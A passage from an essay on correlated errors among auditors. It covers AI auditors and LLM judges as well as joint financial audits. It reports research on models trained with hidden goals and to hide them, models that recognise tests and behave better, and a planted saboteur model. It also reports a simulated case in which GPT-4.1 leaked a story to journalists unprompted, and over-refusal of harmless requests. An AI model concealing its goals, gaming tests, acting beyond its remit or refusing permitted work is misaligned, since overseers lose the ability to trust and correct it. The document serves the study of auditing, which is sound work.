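Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the programmers had already tested their own work. They had deliberately kept their specification short and left out algorithms so that the programs could differ, whereas the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson also objected to counting identical faults, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and joint failure defeats a vote. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence.

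The strongest support for Knight and Leveson is a NASA study of 20 programs, which were developed by a method close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics was on the team that reported it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures. The critics' objection about scale was stronger, because Knight and Leveson's programs were a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson had themselves written that their result might not extend to other programs.

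AI coding agents also made correlated errors in a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The researchers gave the agents the same specification and ran the 48 programs that passed the entry tests on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program.

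Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought their specification didn't cause the shared failures they found. Ambiguity could also lead auditors to make the same errors, because several of them may have to apply the same loosely worded standard.

### What auditors of AI have in common

AI auditors can have more in common than the difficulty of their task. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence by who controls and pays the auditor, which technical components it shares with the system under audit, and whether the audited side could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They focus mainly on an auditor's independence from the system it examines, but the same factors can link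 one auditor to another.

They borrow a simple model from reliability engineering. With probability γ, something that all the auditors share makes them all miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k auditors all miss it is then

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Suppose γ is 10% and each auditor misses 30% of faults overall, which makes q about 22%. Two auditors would then both miss 14.4% of faults, and adding more auditors cannot bring that figure below 10%. Two auditors who shared no components and made fully independent errors would both miss only 9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this comparison is optimistic, because auditors who share no components can still find the same faults hard to detect.

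Auditors most obviously share the developer's evidence. If the developer hands over logs that leave out an incident, proof that nobody has tampered with them won't reveal the omission. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a check of public web records in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the size limit of the tool that made them. Each record was authentic but might cover only part of the original. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a statement of what it covers and leaves out.

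Auditors can also miss the same faults because the developer limits them all to the same interface, testing period, or tools. For example, if none of them can use the tools that the developer's own staff use, they will all miss a fault that appears only with those tools. More skilled auditors would miss it too, but an auditor with different access might find it.

Auditors who use the same public benchmark may all miss whatever its questions don't cover, and the developer may have trained its model on those questions. Auditors may also use public examples to improve their own tools. Each auditor could then get better at finding known problems while the group becomes less likely to find an unfamiliar one. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programming, where testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the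 versions more alike.

Staff and funders affect which questions auditors ask. Researchers who trained in the same few groups may have the same sense of which risks are serious and which results look suspicious. A funder can influence the questions without pressuring anyone, by paying for work on some risks and not others. Hiring from different institutions may not fix this, since the 27 programmers made the same mistakes at two universities 3,000 miles apart.

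The model under test can also cause shared errors. If it recognises a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, every auditor who relies on recognisable tests will get the same false reassurance. New test scenarios help only if the model can't recognise them either. An auditor who examines records of ordinary use, or looks for signs of deception in the model's internal computations, is less likely to make the same error. This is the kind of case Littlewood and Miller had in mind, where faults that are hard to find with one method may be easier to find with another.

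### Language models make the same mistakes

Auditors increasingly use language models to read transcripts, and researchers have directly measured how correlated such models' errors are. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. The original test used sentence pairs, and the result held on two other sets of language questions (equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent judges) and on a task of choosing the better of two answers (2.0).

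Using models from different companies made their errors barely more independent. On the sentence pairs, the average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

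Kohli also checked whether the judges were failing on questions that people find hard, but human disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense depends on who is doing the work. What is hard for language models may not be hard for people, so it makes sense to have people read some of the transcripts. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same sets of language questions.

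Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels whose judges each picked the better answer in the same 400 pairs. Some panels used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and others used frontier models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
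|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three most accurate judges came from three different companies but had the most correlated errors. Frontier models' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, so mixing the two doubled the effective number of judges. But the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the best three frontier models. The effective number measures how much the judges repeat each other, so it can be high even when the judges are inaccurate.

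Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the high correlation between the best models. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the pairs and each judge makes independent errors on 5%. Each judge would appear wrong about 8% of the time, close to the figure for the best three, and the mistakes in the key alone would produce a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key barely changed the correlation for the open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few mistakes in the key affect their correlation much less.

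They also found that average correlation can be misleading. When they gave a small group of judges a shared weakness, the measured correlation sometimes fell even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. This supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubts about relying on one coefficient. The judges were choosing the better of two answers, which is a rather different task from detecting misconduct, so an auditor who wants to know whether two AI tools would miss the same misconduct should test both on transcripts with known examples of it.

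### When many analysts read the same data

Studies of human analysts suggest that a second reading of the same evidence can add information even when auditors' errors share many causes. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Two of these teams picked at random would have reached different verdicts 44% of the time.

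In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after the organisers coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work.

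Neither study had a known correct answer to check against, so they measure disagreement between teams but not the correlation between their errors. Part of the disagreement about red cards also comes from classifying estimates as significant or not, because two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Still, when two teams give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one has made an error that the other doesn't share.

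Reading a safety case also involves many such decisions, such as which tests to trust and how much weight to give a worrying result. Suppose two auditors estimate a risk from the same evidence, and that 20% of the variance in each auditor's error comes from the evidence and 80% from its own judgement. The error correlation is then 0.2, and the two count as 1.67 independent auditors. If the evidence accounts for 80%, they count as only 1.11. A second reading is therefore most useful where the conclusion depends on judgement. The second auditor needs its own evidence if the main worry is that the developer's evidence is incomplete.

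## What happened when several teams audited the same AI model?

To measure how often auditors miss a fault, researchers need a model with a known fault, and the simplest way to get one is to create it. In an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed such games as a way to check whether audits work. In the paper's game, teams of researchers investigated a model that had a hidden goal and had learned to keep it secret.

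One team's success in a game like this shows that a method can work, but finding out which method works best is much harder. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, human auditors can't replay a game because they already know the answer. They also vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Suppose four teams play, two with access to the model's training data and two without, and only the two with access win. If access made no difference and two of the four were going to win anyway, this result would still come up one time in six. The winning teams might also have had better researchers.

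### More attempts with the same tools

AI agents can replay an auditing game because researchers can restart them with no memory of the answer. Anthropic had an investigator agent audit the model with the hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. A single run found the goal 13% of the time, and the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had an outer layer of the agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

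The copies all had the same tools, so the improvement came from making more attempts and combining them. If each copy has a 13% chance of success and the copies work separately, the chance that at least one of k copies finds the goal is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^k

The chance that at least one copy finds the right answer is 43% for four copies and 75% for ten. The pooled rate of 42% is therefore about what four copies would achieve if someone could always recognise the right answer. If Anthropic pooled many more than four, the right answer was probably often among the findings, but a wrong one was chosen instead. A reader with several audit reports can face the same difficulty when one auditor has found the real fault and each of the others has reported something else.

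The calculation treats the copies as independent, which is reasonable because there is only one flaw to find. If there were several flaws of unequal difficulty, the copies would tend to miss the hard ones together, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

Extra attempts also helped because the agent already had tools that could find the answer. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning this game. Another of its agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people still had to read many possibly worrying transcripts.

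Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop and to test its investigator, so the 13% and 42% figures may not hold for other models. The agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so we can't assume that pooling the work of human teams would help by the same amount.

### The same agent with different tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the tools and kept the number of attempts fixed. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or having a secret geopolitical loyalty. The four versions differed in how the researchers implanted the behaviour and how they then trained the model not to confess. An AI investigator audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

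The investigator identified the behaviour in about 37% of its audits using conversation alone, and in more than half using either of the two best tools, which have a second model write many varied prompts.

We can't tell from these averages whether more attempts would have done as well. If every behaviour had a 37% chance of discovery in each audit, four audits would find 84% of them. But if the investigator found the same 37% of behaviours every time, four audits would still find only 37%. The real results lie between the two. Conversation reliably revealed flattery, which turned up in nearly every reply, but often failed to trigger behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances.

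One of the models, for example, always gave enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. An investigator that never claimed to work at Anthropic could not see this behaviour. One of the two best tools prompted the model to write messages from imaginary users. Because the model had learned the behaviour from conversations with Anthropic staff, it wrote messages in which the user claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator sent these messages back, the model responded with gushing praise.

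The contrast was even greater for a model that subtly argued against AI regulation. In one version of it, the investigator never found the behaviour in 16 audits by conversation, but found it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Those 16 failures don't prove that conversation could never work, because a method with a 17% chance of success would fail 16 times in a row about one time in twenty. But even at 17%, it would take about a dozen audits by conversation to have the same chance of finding the behaviour as one audit with the oracle.

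On average across all the models, the oracle was less successful than the best prompting tools. In the group of models that included the one above, it beat plain conversation on only eight of the 14 behaviours. A reader who can have only one auditor should therefore choose one who uses the prompting tools. If the reader already has such an auditor, a second might add more information by using the oracle than by repeating the same method. Littlewood and colleagues found the same advantage when they paired people who read code with people who ran it.

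But giving two auditors different tools doesn't guarantee that they will work differently. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the investigator and checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this check often didn't make the investigator more successful. The investigator typically used a tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but took it for an unimportant quirk. Two audit firms that advertise different methods could likewise end up doing much the same thing.

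AuditBench did not penalize wrong guesses. The investigator could submit up to ten and succeeded if any of them was right. A real audit report that made nine false accusations alongside a true one would be of little use. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included benign models in their test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment and five models are very few. An auditor who catches only half of such saboteurs would catch all three one time in eight, and one who wrongly flags half of all benign models would clear both one time in four.

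### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day. Both companies included their own models for comparison, so the same six models went through two sets of tests. The exercise gives some idea of what a second set of tests adds to the first, but it can't show how many problems both companies missed, because nobody had planted a flaw in the models.

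Anthropic mostly used long simulated conversations in which an AI auditor invented a situation and played the other characters. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would often help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack on a sporting event, when the models' instructions encouraged this. A simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except OpenAI's o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models first suggested that a simulated user seek help, then came to endorse what seemed to be the user's delusions.

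OpenAI wrote that these weaknesses generally matched its existing research priorities. It described Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, spiritual talk and bizarre behaviour as more specialised and outside its own priorities. In one of these tests, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When the board tried to restore the hotels' supply, the model emailed the story to journalists. Nobody had told it to, but the AI auditor had left a list of press contacts for it to find.

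OpenAI's tests of Claude had a different emphasis, including attempts to extract a secret password, disguised requests for forbidden content, and factual questions to be answered from memory. Claude models resisted password extraction very well. Harmful requests rephrased as questions about how people used to do such things succeeded more often with Claude models than with o3. Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the factual questions. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its models.

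The two reports' findings on refusals don't contradict each other, because they measured different kinds of refusal. OpenAI counted refusals to state a fact when the model was unsure, and found that Claude models refused far more often than o3. Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests in situations that looked dangerous, and found that o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

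Each company had built many of its tests around the failings of its own models. Anthropic tested for whistleblowing, which it had first reported in Claude. OpenAI replayed trick conversations to Claude word for word, some of which human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. A developer's own tests will concentrate on the problems it already knows, which is a good reason to want somebody else's. Building tests this way also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Claude did slightly better than o3 on the replayed conversations, but a fresh attack on Claude might have found different weaknesses.

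Outsiders also make mistakes that the developer's own staff would probably avoid. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. The set-up also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which could have made o3 and o4-mini look less capable than they were. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked tactful refusals as failures, most often Claude's. After reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini on that test.

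Anthropic's two auditing agents didn't fully agree with each other either. One worked from 250 prepared scenarios and usually rated o3 at least as highly as the Claude models. The other chose its own tests, mostly short conversations, and ran 50 times on each model. In those runs, o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models at resisting misuse. The agents ran on different versions of Claude, so we can't be sure whether the method or the underlying model caused the difference. Either way, a reader with only the first agent's results would have thought better of o3.

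### Several institutes test one model

Government institutes have compared their methods more systematically. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public question sets. They recorded their choices of method and met weekly. The table gives two results from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

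| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% at first) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The first maths results differed by more than six points, although all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the discrepancy to differences in how their programs extracted the model's final answer and how long they let the model reason. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. If Singapore had been the only tester, it would have had no particular reason to doubt its original score.

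The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the institutes tested the model in different ways, not because of a mistake. The American institute let the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The British and Singaporean institutes used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore added four worked examples. The American institute therefore measured what the model could do with some help, while the British institute measured what it did with almost none. The average of the three scores, 77.8, doesn't describe the model's performance under any of these conditions. The formula for the effective number of auditors doesn't apply either, because it assumes the auditors are estimating the same quantity.

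The network has since changed its name and run a second and a third exercise. The second was about how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025) describes it. The third was about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from nine jurisdictions conducted it.

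In one part of this exercise, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and human annotators and two AI judges decided whether the models had behaved safely. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, if a model started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

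The human annotators disagreed with each other over whether it is always unsafe to unblock a website, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More annotators would not settle such questions, because the disagreement is about what counts as safe. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on criteria for ambiguous tasks before testing begins.

The other part of the exercise tested two open models on hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. On 57% of a set of 79 puzzles, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 49%. Two institutes that each tried such a puzzle once could easily report opposite results without either making an error. Repeating the test helps, but the uncertainty in the success rates shrank only over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

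Repeating the tests didn't fix faults in the tests themselves. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle in all ten attempts. In the case the researchers examined, the agent couldn't download a file it needed, probably because of a restriction on the test machine, since the researchers could open the same file in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machines in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though a more capable model might have worked around the problems.

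The institutes had agreed on a common set-up so that their results would be comparable, but this meant they also shared the faulty puzzles. In 2024 they had caught the scoring problem because they wrote their code separately and got different answers. A network of auditors that standardises its tools too early may lose this way of finding errors.

Seah and colleagues' report also contradicts itself about the effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised. Its statistical analysis found that raising the temperature hurt Model E's performance and had no effect on Model F's, but its summary of key findings swaps the two models. A careful reader can catch the mistake by checking the detailed results, which support the analysis because Model E's average score on the 79 puzzles fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

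### One model, two scores

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another. The foundation produced both scores on the same set of games and stands by both. If two auditors had each published one of them, readers might well have assumed that one auditor had made a mistake.

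The set-ups differ in what Astra retains. In the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter, it also retains its hidden reasoning between requests, and OpenAI's software condenses long conversations so that Astra can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
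| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is the same. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other. Auditors using different set-ups would also reach different conclusions about how much reasoning effort matters. It made a very large difference in the Standard harness and hardly any in the Provider Adapter.

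ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. A regulator who wants to know what Astra could do for a well-equipped user should look at the Provider Adapter score, because the Standard score would badly underestimate the model. The same problem may have affected Anthropic's 2025 tests of o3, which also discarded the model's hidden reasoning between turns, although the effect could have been much smaller.

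OpenAI had drawn attention to the issue before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Many readers nevertheless saw the wrong comparison when Astra was released. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admitted that its own launch article had done the same. The two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's was from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

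## Do two auditors work harder than one, or less hard?

In the running example, each auditor detects 70% of faults whether it works alone or alongside another. But real auditors choose how many tests to run and how many logs to read. If each does less because it relies on the other's checks, the pair can miss many faults even if they share no blind spots.

### A small model of effort

Suppose a developer has a fault and its auditors all miss it with probability e^(−E), where E is their total effort. For two auditors with efforts x₁ and x₂, this probability is e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂), so their errors are independent. A miss costs the responsible auditor 10, through damages or lost reputation. An effort of x costs x²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

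A single auditor keeps working until a little more effort would cost as much as it saves. The marginal cost of effort is x and the marginal saving is 10e^(−x), so the auditor stops where

10e^(−x) = x

The solution is x = 1.75, and the auditor misses the fault 17.5% of the time.

If two auditors split the loss, each pays 5 when both miss the fault, so each stops where 5e^(−E) = x. They make equal efforts, so E = 2x, and doubling both sides gives 10e^(−E) = E. This is the single auditor's equation, so total effort is still 1.75, with each auditor doing half, and they still miss the fault 17.5% of the time. The only gain is that the effort costs 0.76 instead of 1.52, because an auditor's later hours cost more and neither auditor works as long as the single auditor did.

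If each auditor instead bears the full loss of 10 when both miss, each stops where 10e^(−E) = x, which gives 20e^(−E) = E. Total effort E rises to 2.21 and the miss rate falls to 11.0%. Each auditor works 37% less hard than it would alone, but together they do more than one auditor would. If each worked as hard as it would alone, with a miss rate of 17.5%, the chance that both miss would be 3.0%.

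The pair would reach 3.0% if each auditor were penalized for missing a fault even when the other found it. Each would then work as hard as it would alone, because the other's work would not reduce its penalty.

| Who pays for a miss | Effort of each auditor | Fault escapes |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor pays 10 | 1.75 | 17.5% |
| Two auditors pay 5 each if both miss | 0.87 | 17.5% |
| Two auditors pay 10 each if both miss | 1.10 | 11.0% |
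| Two auditors each pay 10 for their own miss | 1.75 | 3.0% |

*Illustration: effort costs x²/2 and errors are independent.*

More effort isn't always better. If the harm to society from a miss is also 10, cutting the chance of a miss from 11.0% to 3.0% adds 1.83 to the cost of effort and prevents 0.80 of expected loss. If the harm is ten times as large, as it easily could be when the auditor's liability is small, the extra effort is well worth making.

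The tie between the first two rows depends on the shape of the cost curve. If every unit of effort costs 1, a single auditor stops where 10e^(−x) = 1 and misses 10% of the time. Two auditors who split the loss stop where their total effort E satisfies 5e^(−E) = 1, and they miss 20%. Even if both bear the full loss, they miss 10%, because each unit of effort by one replaces a unit by the other. If costs rise more steeply than in the table, two auditors who split the loss miss less often than one. With a cost of x³/3, they miss 16.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a single auditor, because sharing the work spares each of them the most costly units of effort.

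### Big firms and small firms

Accountants have long used a version of this arrangement called a joint audit, in which two firms examine the same accounts and sign one shared opinion. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, built what they believed was the first theoretical model of it. They compared the fee and the precision of the combined evidence, meaning how closely it lets auditors estimate the true figures, under three arrangements: an audit by one big firm, a joint audit by two big firms, and a joint audit by a big firm and a small one.

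In the model, a big firm can produce an extra unit of precision more cheaply than a small one, and it bears a larger share of the losses from a misstatement, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Under these assumptions, two big firms together produce the same precision as one, for a lower fee. A big firm and a small firm together produce less precision than the big firm alone.

The small model above can produce both results. Two equal auditors who split the loss do the same total work as one, at half the cost. Now suppose the small firm's effort costs twice as much as the big firm's, and that the big firm pays 8 of the loss and the small firm 2. The big firm stops where 8e^(−E) = x. The small firm's marginal cost is 2x, so it stops where 2e^(−E) = 2x, or e^(−E) = x. Adding the two efforts gives E = 9e^(−E), and the fault escapes 18.7% of the time instead of 17.5%. The big firm does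 less because it no longer bears the whole loss, and the small firm's work is too expensive to make up the difference.

In this illustration, the miss rate is higher because the small firm is less efficient than the big one. If the small firm were as efficient, the miss rate would return to 17.5% however the two divided the loss. As it is, making the small firm pay half the loss raises the miss rate to 20.9%, because more of the responsibility then falls on the less efficient firm.

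The result mattered because the European Commission had proposed in 2010 that big and small firms audit jointly. It hoped this would help smaller firms win large clients and reduce the market dominance of the Big Four accounting networks. Deng and colleagues warned that it could harm audit quality. They found that the big–small pair would also charge less than a single big firm if the two were nearly equally efficient and the big firm bore most of the loss. Their fee results all leave out any fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could make a joint audit more expensive than a single one.

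Their argument treats the second firm mainly as another source of the same kind of effort. A second auditor may also know things the first doesn't. Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani allowed for this in a 2021 model, which the audit firm Forvis Mazars quotes in a collection of research on joint audits. They found that joint audits can be both better and cheaper than single ones. They agree that free-riding is most likely between dissimilar auditors, and suggest giving more of the work to the more expert one. In *Joint audit*, Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam make the psychological argument that a second auditor may be less attached to the first one's explanation of the figures and more inclined to question it. A model where auditors choose only how much work to do leaves out both benefits.

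### Joint audits in France

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966, and extended the rule in 1984 to every company that prepares consolidated accounts. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) reviews what this and similar rules have achieved. In the early 1990s, about 20% of the hundred largest French companies had two auditors from the same network, so the two were hardly independent of each other. The profession banned the practice in 1993. Its standards now require a balanced division of work, though in 2011 the French market regulator still found some pairs with very unequal fees.

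Because all these companies have two auditors, France has no comparable group with one. *Assessing France's joint audit requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) therefore compares companies by how many of their two auditors are Big Four firms. Companies with one Big Four auditor showed fewer signs of inflated profits than companies with none, and companies with two showed fewer still. We would expect this if two strong firms do better work than a strong and a weak one. But the paper also found that companies with many outside shareholders were more likely to choose Big Four firms, and such companies may keep better accounts for other reasons.

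A 2013 study by Lobo and colleagues bears more directly on free-riding. As Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarise it, having two Big Four auditors didn't improve what French companies disclosed about impairment tests, which check whether assets are still worth their value in the accounts. Lobo and colleagues explained this as a prisoner's dilemma. Pressing a client for better disclosure is unpleasant, and each auditor would bear only part of the reputational damage if neither did it. The explanation fits the finding, but the researchers inferred it from a model and didn't observe how hard the auditors worked.

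One case goes against the idea that small firms free-ride on the work of big ones. In the early 2000s Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest audit firms in the world, stayed silent about how the media company Vivendi Universal had accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, exposed the irregularity with the support of the market regulator. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues take the case as evidence that joint liability gives auditors a strong reason to speak up. It may equally show that this firm was brave, and we can't infer from one case how often small firms stay quiet.

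### Denmark before and after

Denmark required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 and abolished the rule at the start of 2005, mainly because of the cost. Researchers could therefore compare the same companies with two auditors and then, in most cases, with one, which was not possible in France.

The Danish rule had been a weak form of joint audit. H2A, the French audit regulator, notes that the law didn't specify how the two firms should share the work. Often one of them billed more than 80% of the fees. The small model would predict little effect from adding such a second auditor, because a firm with a minor share of the work and the loss has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

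*Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that companies switching to one auditor paid lower fees for a short time, but only if one of their two auditors had been dominant. This would make sense if those companies had been paying the junior firm for very little work. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, an earlier version of the research found the opposite, with the discount arising mainly where both firms had a significant share of the audit. The fee results are therefore unreliable evidence of how much work the second auditor did.

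The Danish studies found no difference in quality between joint and single audits. Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, compared audits by a single big firm with joint audits that included one or two big firms. They found no difference in their measure of profit manipulation between 2004 and 2008, and the finance directors they surveyed hadn't noticed a difference in quality either. A 2017 study by Lesage and colleagues, covering 2002 to 2010, also found no effect.

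Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality in the Context of the European Blue Chips*, question how much these comparisons can establish, because other things changed in the same years. For example, the European Union made rotation of audit partners compulsory, and Danish listed companies moved to international accounting standards at almost exactly the time they were allowed to drop their second auditor. If the new standards improved the accounts while the loss of an auditor made them worse, the two effects could have cancelled out.

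### Companies that choose a second auditor

The most favourable evidence comes from Sweden, where many companies choose to have two auditors. In 2012 Zerni and colleagues found that these companies reported profits more cautiously, showed fewer signs of manipulation, and had better credit ratings than companies with one auditor. They also paid more for their audits, which is consistent with the auditors doing more work.

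However, a company that chooses to have a second auditor is probably unusual. Its owners may insist on careful bookkeeping, in which case the accounts would have been good even with one auditor. Swedish law also lets minority shareholders ask for a second auditor, and shareholders who use this right are likely to be watching the managers closely in other ways. Auditors also choose their clients, and good auditors may avoid risky companies. Selection could also make joint audits look worse than they are, if companies appoint a second auditor because they are already in trouble.

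Zerni and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching private companies that had joint audits with similar companies that had a single Big Four auditor. They had too few listed companies to do the same. Matching makes the comparison fairer on size, debt and other recorded characteristics, but it can't directly adjust for how honest the managers are, because that isn't recorded.

*Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* examines listed Finnish and Swedish companies where two partners from the same firm led the audit together. Quality may have been higher than in a single partner's audit when the two worked in the same office and the audit was difficult. When they worked in different offices, quality was no different and the fee was slightly lower. This may be because partners in the same office can see whether the other is doing the work, whereas partners in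 different offices mostly divide it.

### Why the accounts are a poor measure of the audit

Nobody can directly observe how good an audit was, so most of these studies look for signs of manipulation in the audited accounts, usually abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet turned into cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for, and managers can inflate profit by overstating them.

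Garcia-Blandon and colleagues estimate a company's normal working capital from the previous year's ratio of working capital to sales. Suppose a company had working capital of 20 and sales of 100 last year. If sales are 110 this year, the method predicts working capital of 22. If the company reports 25, the extra 3 counts as abnormal, and the researchers divide it by total assets to compare companies of different sizes. The extra 3 could come from invented sales or from a large customer who paid in January instead of December.

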